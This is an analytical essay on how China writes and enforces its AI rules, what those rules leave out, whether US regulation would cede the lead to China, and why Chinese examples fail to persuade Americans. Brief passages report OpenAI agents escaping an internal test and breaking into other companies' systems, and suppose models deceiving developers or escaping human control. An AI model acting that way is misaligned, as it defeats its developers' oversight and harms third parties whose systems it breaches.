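The CAC usually drafts a rule with several ministries, publishes it for comment and revises it. A rule can take effect less than seven months after the draft is published. The CAC published its draft on AI companions on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The final version appeared in April and took effect in July.

Comments on a draft can change a rule substantially. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, given them three months to retrain a model after a fault, and imposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve the data, drops the deadline and the fines, and explicitly exempts research and in-house use. PwC (2023) found that the final version reflected feedback from stakeholders and showed more support for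 innovation. The CAC's December draft of the companion rules covered emotional interaction in general, but the final text covers only continuing interaction and excludes customer service, work assistants and education.

Companies also help write the technical standards. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 safety standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This gives regulators technical knowledge and makes them less likely to set requirements that companies cannot meet, but it also lets companies influence the tests they will have to pass.

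Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who spoke at Senator Sanders's meeting, calls the Chinese approach "agile governance". Xue chaired the committee that made it one of China's eight AI governance principles in 2019. In Xue's account, regulators cannot foresee all the risks of a new technology, but if they wait until they understand it fully, harmful practices may already be too profitable to stop. Xue therefore wants regulators to act early with simple rules and revise them often. Xue also wants them to punish lightly at first, because companies make honest mistakes with new technology and will hide them if the penalties are severe.

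China issued its rules quickly, which supports this account, and the provisional measures were easier to revise than a statute would have been. Light punishment is harder to defend when a company breaks a rule deliberately. Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) from new shares in July 2026, so a $30,000 fine would be negligible. The threat of suspending its chatbot would be serious, but a regulator that also wants the company to succeed may hesitate to use it.

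Agile governance also assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to learn from. That assumption is reasonable for a misleading advertisement or an addictive app, but much less so for a system that could escape its developer's control.

### How strictly China enforces them

The CAC enforces the rules largely through campaigns. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, it dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's bulletin. In the first phase of a similar campaign in 2025, it dealt with about 3,500 products. These figures don't show how severe the enforcement was, since a regulator can deal with a product by ordering a small correction or by removing it from app stores. The CAC's filing notices list only the services it accepts, so outsiders cannot work out how many it rejects.

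Punishments for skipping the procedure have often been mild. In 2024, for example, a district office in Chongqing found a company offering the public access to ChatGPT without an assessment. The office warned the company and made it stop.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has made the best-known case that enforcement is lenient. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argued that the Interim Measures and local AI laws gave the Chinese public little protection, and that they mainly served to signal government support for the industry and to coordinate the officials, investors and companies building it. Zhang warned that such leniency could let regulators fall behind the technology until an accident forced them to act.

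CSET's translators have similar doubts about the 2025 standard. They are unsure whether regulators can enforce its stricter parts, such as the limits on personal and copyrighted data, when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so often.

This leniency has exceptions. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one developer of Alien Chat, a companion app, to four years in prison and another to 18 months. The court held that they had produced obscene material for profit, because the app's characters had sexual conversations with paying users. The developers appealed. Both the case and Zhang's argument are consistent with a system in which companies can expect lenient treatment over copyright or data protection but risk severe punishment over pornography or politics.

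### Politics, consumers and severe risks

The table sorts the main requirements by purpose. "Recommended" includes the safety standard, which companies follow in practice because they need a filing number.

| Purpose | Binding | Recommended or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | Ban on content that threatens the state or socialist values; filing of services that could influence opinion; duty to report illegal content | Keyword lists, test questions and refusal rates |
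| Protecting consumers and children | Labels, privacy, a switch for personalised feeds, no virtual partners for minors | An easy way for users to keep their chats out of training |
| Preventing severe harm | General cybersecurity duties; ethics review of some projects | National AI safety framework, company commitments, Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines |

The standard's testing requirements emphasize socialist values and equal treatment. A company must write at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in those areas, but only 20 for each of the other 14, which concern matters such as privacy, trade secrets and accuracy. The 17 risks therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks. Not all 850 are political, since the 17 risks include terrorism, violence, pornography and discrimination by sex or age, but incitement to overthrow the system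 is listed first.

None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. A reviewer could object to weapons instructions under a broader item, such as danger to people's health or content that another law prohibits. But the company does not have to ask its chatbot any questions about making a pathogen, so it could pass the review without anyone finding out how the chatbot would respond.

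Before the 2025 standard, companies used an earlier version, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It told them to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard omits this passage, and the committee that wrote both documents now addresses loss of control in its separate, non-binding safety framework.

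The Chinese government funds research on severe AI risks, and general criminal law still applies to anyone who builds a weapon. But China's binding AI rules do not require developers to measure these risks before releasing a model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, never refused CAISI's requests to build software exploits, and the official test would not have required the company to find that out.

Two binding rules could do more. One is a set of measures on ethics review that ten government departments issued in spring 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures as turning general principles into steps that a company can carry out and others can check. Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up a committee to review it. Some projects that could strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. The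 committee belongs to the organisation it reviews, so its independence is uncertain, but it can examine a project before the public uses it.

The other rule, in force since November 2025, requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The rule could apply if an AI system broke into a hospital's computers, but probably not if it only tried to deceive its developers in a test.

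### What escapes the rules

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it to write code or design the next model without filing it. The Measures also don't cover products offered only to foreign users. The rules on AI companions have similar limits. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that even their broader draft left out in-house use and overseas products.

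The exemption makes sense if the danger is what a chatbot tells millions of people, but much less sense if the danger is loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were in an internal test. A Chinese developer could run the same test without a filing number, and the cybersecurity rules would apply only because the agents had broken into other companies' systems.

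Open-weight models also fall partly outside the system. A company that runs one as a public chatbot in China must file the service. But the Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention publishing a model's weights, so they do not require a developer to pass any test before making the weights available for download worldwide. The filing process protects foreign users of a Chinese open-weight model only if the developer has built the same safeguards into the weights.

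The CAC has even less authority over the armed forces and security services. Their internal systems are not services to the public, and the Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the armed forces. The Ministry of Public Security helps issue and enforce many of the rules, but the filing process does not require it to submit its internal surveillance models.

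## Would regulating AI at home hand the lead to China?

A short testing period before release would probably reduce the United States' lead only slightly, while a long halt by the United States alone would probably eliminate it. Chinese developers advanced quickly under heavy rules, so rapid progress is possible under regulation, but nobody knows how fast they would have advanced without the rules.

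### The race argument

American technology executives were making the race argument years before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, as Transformer recounts. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Yet that same year a regulatory crackdown cost Chinese technology companies about $1 trillion in market value, according to Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay that rejects the race argument.

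The strongest form of the argument has four premises: rules slow developers down, the American lead is small, losing it would be very serious, and China would not slow down in return.

Rules can slow developers down. Engineers preparing a model for inspectors are not building the next one, and a company waiting for a decision earns nothing from its product. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks it reasonable to test the most capable models before release, but she said in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) that slow reviews could greatly reduce innovation and speed. Some rules have the opposite effect. After Congress limited cardholders' liability for credit card fraud in 1974, payment networks had to bear more of the losses, and they developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks to detect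 fraud.

The lead is also only about three to eight months on most measures, so a delay of even a few months matters. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

How much losing the lead would matter depends on what the lead is for. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Lawfare quotes, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The economic part is doubtful. Jeffrey Ding (2023), a political scientist, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy can predict long-term growth better than its ability to invent. The security part is stronger, because a few months' lead in finding software flaws gives defenders time to fix them. In May 2026 Amodei put China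 six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model about ten weeks later, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

The premise that China would not slow down in return is the easiest to support, since Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown in September. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, an editorial against a moratorium on new data centres, argues that the leading country will shape the rules for AI, so a country that gives up its lead also gives up influence over safety. The editorial exaggerates when it says Chinese firms have "unlimited support from the state". Kyle Chan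 of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that shortages of both capital and chips were holding Chinese laboratories back. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Someone could accept all four premises and still support a particular rule. The argument defeats a rule only if the rule causes a delay that is large compared with the lead, and that has to be worked out for each rule.

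### The 2026 executive order

The argument that regulation would hand the lead to China delayed a US executive order on testing new AI models on 21 May 2026. Trump called off the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that Trump thought the order "could have been a blocker".

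There may have been other reasons for the postponement. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that Trump also changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry figures. His stated reason fits the race argument poorly, because in the same remarks he called the American lead "very substantial", and a short delay is less of a threat to a large lead than to a fragile one.

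Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two versions and found them much the same, except that the signed one cut the government's access to a new model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change a minor win for the technology industry and thought Sacks had won on timing but lost the larger dispute.

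The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies write a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
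4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The process is voluntary. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The period of up to 30 days runs until the partners get the model. Press reports such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) say it runs until public release, which could come later. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model likely to escape human control would not qualify for testing on that ground.

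In August the White House said it would not publish the detailed framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Developers may feel less free to refuse than the text suggests, because the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew them from everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and access began to return the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.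 The administration had worried about a voluntary review, but its own action kept a leading American model off the market for 19 days.

### Two replies that use China's example

The day after Trump signed the order, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment replied to the race argument in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Sheehan (2026) points out that China largely caught up with the United States during four years when it had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world. Chinese developers had to vet their training data and test their models before release, which was far more work than either version of Trump's order involved.

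When the chatbot rules took effect in 2023, China's best models were well behind, and the gap looked likely to grow. Instead, Chinese companies began to produce models that could compete with American ones, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 knocked hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology shares. Sheehan thinks money, researchers and computing power matter much more than policy, but he also credits China's practice of regulating through narrow rules that officials can issue quickly and revise. Regulators who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with companies, and enforcement became more reasonable.

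Sheehan claims that a country can compete and regulate at the same time, not that regulation helped China catch up or that Washington should copy Beijing's rules. But "four years" overstates how long the evidence covers, because the chatbot rules, which affected frontier developers the most, had been in force for less than three.

In an earlier reply, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that China was too far behind to take advantage if the United States regulated AI. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models trailed by at least two or three years. Baidu had launched its Ernie chatbot with prerecorded examples, and 17 of the Chinese models they examined ran on Nvidia chips, compared with three on Chinese ones.

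Toner, Xiao and Ding's estimate that China trailed by "years, not months" was plainly wrong within two years. In Epoch AI's measurements, the gap from 2023 to 2025 averaged seven months and never exceeded 14. Part of the difference may lie in the method, since Epoch AI compares test scores and the researchers were giving a general impression. Their prediction that China would not surge ahead has been more accurate, as American companies still make the best models.

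These two replies attack different premises of the race argument and rely on opposite facts. Toner, Xiao and Ding denied that the lead was small. They largely accepted that heavy rules slow developers down, and warned that China's could prove "a real impediment" to its own companies. Sheehan accepts that the lead has shrunk and uses this to question how much rules slow anyone down. An advocate of regulation who said in 2023 that China was far behind because of its rules, and in 2026 that it had caught up despite them, would need to explain what had changed. Part of the explanation is that Toner, Xiao and Ding were criticising draft rules, which Beijing softened before they took effect.

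### Would China have gone faster without its rules?

Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, and would be only four months behind if China had never regulated them. The rules have then slowed China by three months. But an observer sees only the seven-month gap, which could also exist if the rules had caused no delay. To measure the delay, a researcher would need to know how far behind China would be without the rules, which can't be observed.

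Several other things happened while China was regulating, and most of them could have hidden the cost:

- **Gaps in the rules.** Chinese companies can train models without filing them, and fines are usually small. A developer whose chatbot is waiting for approval can carry on building the next model. China's progress is therefore evidence about rules on release, and says little about limits on training.
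- **State support and talent.** Governments at every level back the industry, and Sheehan notes that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. A country without these strengths might have suffered more from the same rules. Light regulation is no substitute for them either. Japan's AI law has no penalties, but no Japanese developer has matched the best Chinese ones.
- **Learning from the leader.** Toner, Xiao and Ding compared China to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Chinese developers could read American research, see which products worked and, in some cases, train on the outputs of American models. One ChinaFile contributor wrote that Chinese laboratories all began to chase coding ability after Anthropic identified it as the route to self-improving AI. A follower can make up for lost time by copying, but the leader has nobody to copy.

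American export controls left Chinese developers short of chips in the same years that China was regulating AI. Their progress is therefore more impressive than it looks, and the rules are unlikely to have been crippling too. But the shortage could also have hidden some of the harm the rules did. A company with plenty of chips would lose two months of sales if it had to wait that long for permission to launch, but the wait may matter little to a company with too few chips to serve many customers.

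The gap narrowed after China's rules arrived in 2023, then widened again. This is rough evidence that regulation was not the main influence on China's position, since regulation should have widened the gap and kept it wide. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models came closest to closed ones around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and were further behind afterwards. (Chinese companies made many of the leading open models, but the analysis does not compare countries directly.) China did not lift its chatbot rules in January 2025 or impose a much harsher system just afterwards, so something else must have driven most of the change in both directions, most likely chips and money. In November 2026 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, blamed export controls, China's immature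 chip technology and a crackdown on distillation for a gap that might reach nine months.

This is reasonable evidence that the rules were not the largest influence on China's progress. The figures are too noisy to show a smaller effect of a month or two.

### Delays, paperwork and what companies say

More direct evidence shows that the rules did burden some companies. Sheehan reports that some waited several months for permission to launch, and that others gave up on generative AI after seeing the requirements and turned to industrial uses. Toner, Xiao and Ding found startups moving abroad partly to escape Chinese regulation, though the startups also wanted foreign investment and hoped to avoid American restrictions.

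Baidu's experience shows how hard it is to measure the delay caused by regulation. It unveiled Ernie in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, more than five months later. But the chatbot rules took effect only in mid-August, and the early version made mistakes in basic arithmetic, so Baidu might have held it back without the rules. Even Beijing's recent average of two months for filing is twice the maximum in Trump's order.

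The paperwork is probably cheap for a large company. The official safety standard requires at least 3,000 test questions and 5,000 human checks. If each question takes ten minutes to write and each check takes five, the work comes to about 900 hours, or half a year for one employee. Filtering the rest of the data and retraining a model that fails would cost more, but still little compared with Alibaba's $53 billion. The burden would be much heavier for a startup with 20 staff.

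Censorship may do more harm by making the product worse. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao in private that the country's language models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers had only crude ways to control what a model said, so to be safe they had to block a lot of harmless conversation. An American test for cyber capabilities would not create this problem, which is one reason the effects of regulation in China are a poor guide to its effects in America.

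In public, Chinese executives complain more about chips than about regulation. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. This fits Chan's testimony, but it is weak evidence that the rules are a light burden, because a Chinese executive can criticise American export controls freely and has good reason not to criticise the regulator who approves his products.

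China's experience therefore refutes the strongest version of the race argument, that any serious regulation ruins a country's chances. It does not refute the narrower claim that a particular American rule would slow companies so much that China would take the lead. People who make that claim also need evidence for it, and pointing to China in general is not enough.

### Testing before release compared with a halt

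Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that can be used to compare delays of different lengths. The last two columns show how much of a three-month or eight-month lead each delay would use up if China lost no time.

| Measure | Length | Index points | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
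| Hold on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | 0.7 | 21% | 8% |
| Testing under the signed order | Up to 30 days | 1.2 | 33% | 12% |
| Testing under the cancelled draft | Up to 90 days | 3.5 | 99% | 37% |
| Halt by the United States alone | 1 year | 14 | All of it | All of it |

For testing, these figures are upper limits, because developers already spend weeks checking a new model and government testers can work at the same time. The delay also does not build up from one model to the next. If every American model came out 30 days late, companies could keep training in the meantime, so after five years the public would still be 30 days behind where it could have been.

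Most measurements of the lead use release dates, so a testing period before release could shrink the measured lead without changing what American laboratories can do. It might also slow Chinese developers, because they cannot train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic's 19-day hold seems to have done it no lasting damage, since its Fable 5.2 topped Raschka's comparison in December.

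Reviews would set developers back more if they overran their deadline or if developers could not use the model internally during them. AI now helps to build its own successors, so a ban on internal use would slow research as well as sales. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a rule of this kind. Cooksey also mentions the worry that a voluntary system will later become mandatory. That is a reason to look closely at each extension, but it does not mean the first 30 days would set developers back much.

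A halt is different because it delays progress by a month for every month it lasts. If the United States alone halted for a year and Chinese developers kept up their present speed, China would end up four to nine months ahead.

Chinese developers might not keep up their current speed if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the size of the gap after such a slowdown matters more than its size today. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If half of China's progress came from the United States and stopped when American development halted, a six-month lead would last a year. In practice, China would probably not slow down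 immediately, because its developers could keep learning from existing American models until they had matched them.

China's rules offer almost no evidence on whether halting the training of larger models would make a country fall behind, because Beijing has never imposed a halt on its leading developers. Supporters of a halt therefore have to defend it on other grounds. China's pre-launch reviews resemble the testing in Trump's order, but they are longer and mandatory, so they are of some use in judging a testing rule.

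## Why has pointing to China's rules failed to persuade Americans?

American critics have objected more to China as a source of advice than to anything specific in its AI rules. Politicians of both parties back some very similar rules, such as limits on chatbot companions for children, when the argument for them doesn't involve China. No published poll or experiment seems to have directly measured what Americans think of China's AI rules, so most explanations for the rules' poor reception rest on what politicians and commentators have said in public.

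### Three uses of the Chinese example

China specialists usually treat the rules as tools that other countries could borrow. Matt Sheehan made this case in *Foreign Policy* in 2023, and his paper *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) gives the algorithm registry as an example. Chinese officials built the registry for recommendation algorithms and then reused it for synthetic media and chatbots, which made each new rule easier to write than the last. A government could use such a registry for censorship, but another country could use the same tool for democratic oversight.

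Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* recommends borrowing China's requirements to label deepfakes and to get a person's consent before altering their face or voice, but rejects the political controls in the same rules. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI* (2023) looks at questions that Beijing had settled while Western governments were still debating them, such as whether to license AI services and who should be responsible for illegal content. Three of the first five companies that China approved were startups. The essay treats this as a sign that licensing need not favour large firms, but five companies are too few to show that.

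Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, presented China as a rival to outdo. In April 2023, the week Beijing published its draft chatbot rules, he called them a wake-up call and said the United States must not let China write the rules for AI, according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. His framework would have required companies to let independent experts test AI before release.

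This argument appeals to a fear of falling behind, which can just as easily support helping American companies go faster. Omaar (2023), in *Senator Schumer Should Maintain Resolve in the U.S. Approach to AI Regulation*, replied that the existing light-touch approach had served the country well. Thirteen months later, Schumer and three colleagues released a plan for Congress that GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer's light-touch plan for AI* described as closer to a spending plan than to regulation. The plan called for $32 billion for AI research and innovation. Many things besides China shaped it, so it is only weak evidence that the rivalry pushed Schumer towards spending.

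Supporters of a treaty also cite China's rules as a sign that Beijing would cooperate. They argue that if China already restrains its own AI companies and its leading scientists fear superintelligence, it might also accept international limits. This is the weakest of the three uses, because China's rules control what chatbots tell the Chinese public, and a government can want that for its own reasons and still refuse foreign inspectors.

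### The Sanders panel

The best-known attempt to have Chinese experts heard in Washington was Senator Bernie Sanders's panel at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The four guests were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who joined by video from China.

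The panel spent only a few minutes on Chinese regulation. In Pekingnology's transcript, Sanders asked what China was doing about AI's risks, and Xue described a layered system that starts with general principles, followed by laws on privacy and data, then rules for particular technologies such as chatbots. Xue said that governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together, and that the system still had weaknesses but had supported China's progress in AI. When Sanders asked about children, Xue said that rules always have to catch up with technology, and Zeng brought up China's new rules on AI companions. Neither suggested that the United States should copy any of this, and nobody on the panel mentioned Chinese censorship.

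The other two guests used American examples. Tegmark complained that a Washington sandwich shop has to pass a health inspection, while a company can legally build a superintelligence it doesn't know how to control. He wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as drug and car makers do. Krueger said "what about China?" was now the most common response when he called for a slowdown. He did not believe the US government had ever seriously asked China to stop.

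Fox News reported that Sanders was facing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". The Washington Post's editorial board ran the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous".

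Sanders defended the panel to reporters before it began, saying that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). The next day he wrote that he did not understand how anyone could ignore the world's leading AI scientists when they warned that AI might escape human control.

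Fox News, Bessent and Andreessen all made their criticisms before the panel started, so they were reacting to the guest list and Sanders's record, not to what Xue and Zeng said about China's rules. The Post did respond to the discussion, and noted that the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the United Nations.

Sanders's politics also make this a poor test of whether China's example can persuade Americans. He calls himself a democratic socialist, and a month earlier he had proposed a ban on building new AI data centres. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called that ban "idiocy" because it would give China an edge. If a Republican known for opposing Beijing had invited the same guests, the response might have been milder.

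Some critics on the left objected for reasons unrelated to China. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Alex Hanna was disappointed that Sanders was going "deeper into the doomer space", a reference to people who believe AI might wipe out humanity.

### Objections to the rules

One reason is the rules' link to censorship. Sheehan, who wants Americans to study the rules, wrote that controlling information was a central goal of all three early regulations. The Brookings essay also favours engagement but concedes that public talks with Chinese regulators could help legitimise a "draconian" speech policy.

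David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more broadly about government control. Stoll quotes him as saying that the greatest danger of AI is George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*, because AI safety proposals always increase that control. To someone who thinks this way, China's rules are a warning, because officials there must approve chatbots before release and use that power to decide what the chatbots may say.

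The best reply is that Americans could adopt the useful parts separately. Requiring consent before cloning someone's voice has no political content, and neither does testing whether a model can write malware. American courts would also probably strike down an order requiring a chatbot to express particular political views. This reply works well for individual measures, but less well for the filing system, because China designed that system for services that could influence public opinion. An American version would need a short list of what officials may test and a way to appeal.

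Some Americans also see China's rules as a disadvantage for China. In 2023, Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* reported that many people in the technology industry thought regulation slowed progress, so they saw China's lead in regulating as an advantage for the United States. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* similarly argues that information control and innovation do not naturally go together. Anyone who believes this will want to avoid rules like China's.

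**The Party's power over the law.** Axios also found that very few people in the West expected the rules to restrain the Chinese government. The Asia Society paper calls the system "rule by, not of, law" because phrases such as disrupting "economic and social order" let officials punish almost anyone they choose. Two days before the panel, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, gave the example of Beijing's recent decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus after the deal had closed. Beijing had also kept the founders from leaving the country during its review.

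Sheehan replies that the rules still change what companies build. Even if Xi does not obey the law, an American regulator could learn from China whether hidden labels survive when people repost an image.

The objection matters more for a treaty, since no Chinese court could make the Party keep one. In a Wall Street Journal column reproduced in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), Jack Butler opposed any collaboration with China on AI, arguing that the Soviet Union often broke its arms agreements and complied only when it faced credible American force. That history supports strict verification and penalties, but it doesn't show that the agreements were worthless, and the United States kept signing them.

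People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have a different reason to be unimpressed, because China's official chatbot test does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. When Sanders asked about the dangers of AI, his Chinese guests could point to rules on chatbots, privacy and AI companions, but not to any binding limit on superintelligence.

China came closer to such a limit in April 2023. The Brookings essay notes that the draft chatbot rules covered research and development, which could have let regulators see dangerous work before release. The final version dropped that coverage, apparently because Beijing cared more about speed. An American opponent of regulation could fairly say that China itself gave way to the race argument.

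Defenders of China's example can answer that a country could use the same procedures for better tests, such as 1,000 questions about biological weapons instead of forbidden content. These tests would still not cover models that a company uses only internally.

This may be the best reason to doubt that China's rules are a model for preventing catastrophe, but it probably did little to turn Washington against the panel. Fox News, Bessent, Stoll and Butler criticized China's intentions or its surveillance, or stressed the need to stay ahead. None of them complained that China's safety tests were too weak.

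### Objections to the messenger

In Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), Joe Grogan, a former adviser to Trump, called Xue and Zeng "top Chinese AI officials" whose presence legitimised China's approach. Both do have links to the state, since they sit on the national AI governance committee and Tsinghua is a state university. Chinese academics also cannot safely attack the Party in public, so Americans have reason to wonder what they leave out. Xue's claim that the two countries are not in an AI race also suits Beijing.

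But experts with no connection to the government would be much less useful for finding out what it might accept. Xue and Zeng have also gone further than Beijing by signing the call for a ban on superintelligence. Zeng also argues, according to Stoll's own article, that AI drives mass surveillance and discrimination. That would be an odd message for Beijing to promote, since it relies heavily on surveillance.

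Americans who suggest working with China meet similar distrust. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked for China's help in setting safety rules. A few days later the writer Geoffrey Cain told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023) that this was "mind-boggling", because China had built a vast AI surveillance system that alerts the police when someone unfurls a banner. Altman is neither Chinese nor a socialist, so dislike of Sanders and his guests can't fully explain the distrust.

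A proposal may lose support simply because people associate it with an opponent, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. In a 1980s experiment, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Of those told it came from Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44 percent of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

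The reaction to Sanders looks similar. Fox News quoted the conservative commentator Steve Guest, who joked that the "communist" Sanders was looking to the Chinese Communist Party for leadership on AI. But distrusting a rival's proposal can be rational, since Gorbachev would hardly have offered a plan he thought was bad for the Soviet Union. A rule that China applies to its own companies gives less reason for suspicion, because China presumably didn't write it to weaken the United States.

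Reactive devaluation may explain how Americans have received China's AI rules, but this is a guess. A researcher could check by describing the same safety test to two groups of Americans and telling only one group that China already uses it.

### Who gains from the race argument

AI companies benefit when officials see regulation as helping China. In *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, Mollman (2023) reports Andreessen's account that officials were hostile to technology companies until he mentioned China, and then wanted those companies to succeed and beat the Chinese. Andreessen now sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

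Industry money also helped to spread criticism of the panel. Robert Wright's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, in NonZero, describes posts by Nathan Leamer, who runs the group Build American AI. Leamer called the Chinese guests members of "CCP-controlled organizations" and shared posts accusing Sanders of surrendering to China. His group is backed by the political fund Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave the fund $25 million, and its other donors include Andreessen's investment firm and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) similarly charges that the government and large technology companies use fear of China to win over Americans who oppose building data centres.

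This explains who has a reason to repeat the race argument and who can pay to spread it. It doesn't show that the argument is false or that the donors don't believe it. Many people who distrust China don't share the industry's interests, and some support export controls that cost American chipmakers sales. Wright's evidence also doesn't show how many minds the campaign changed, since officials who already feared China may have needed little persuading.

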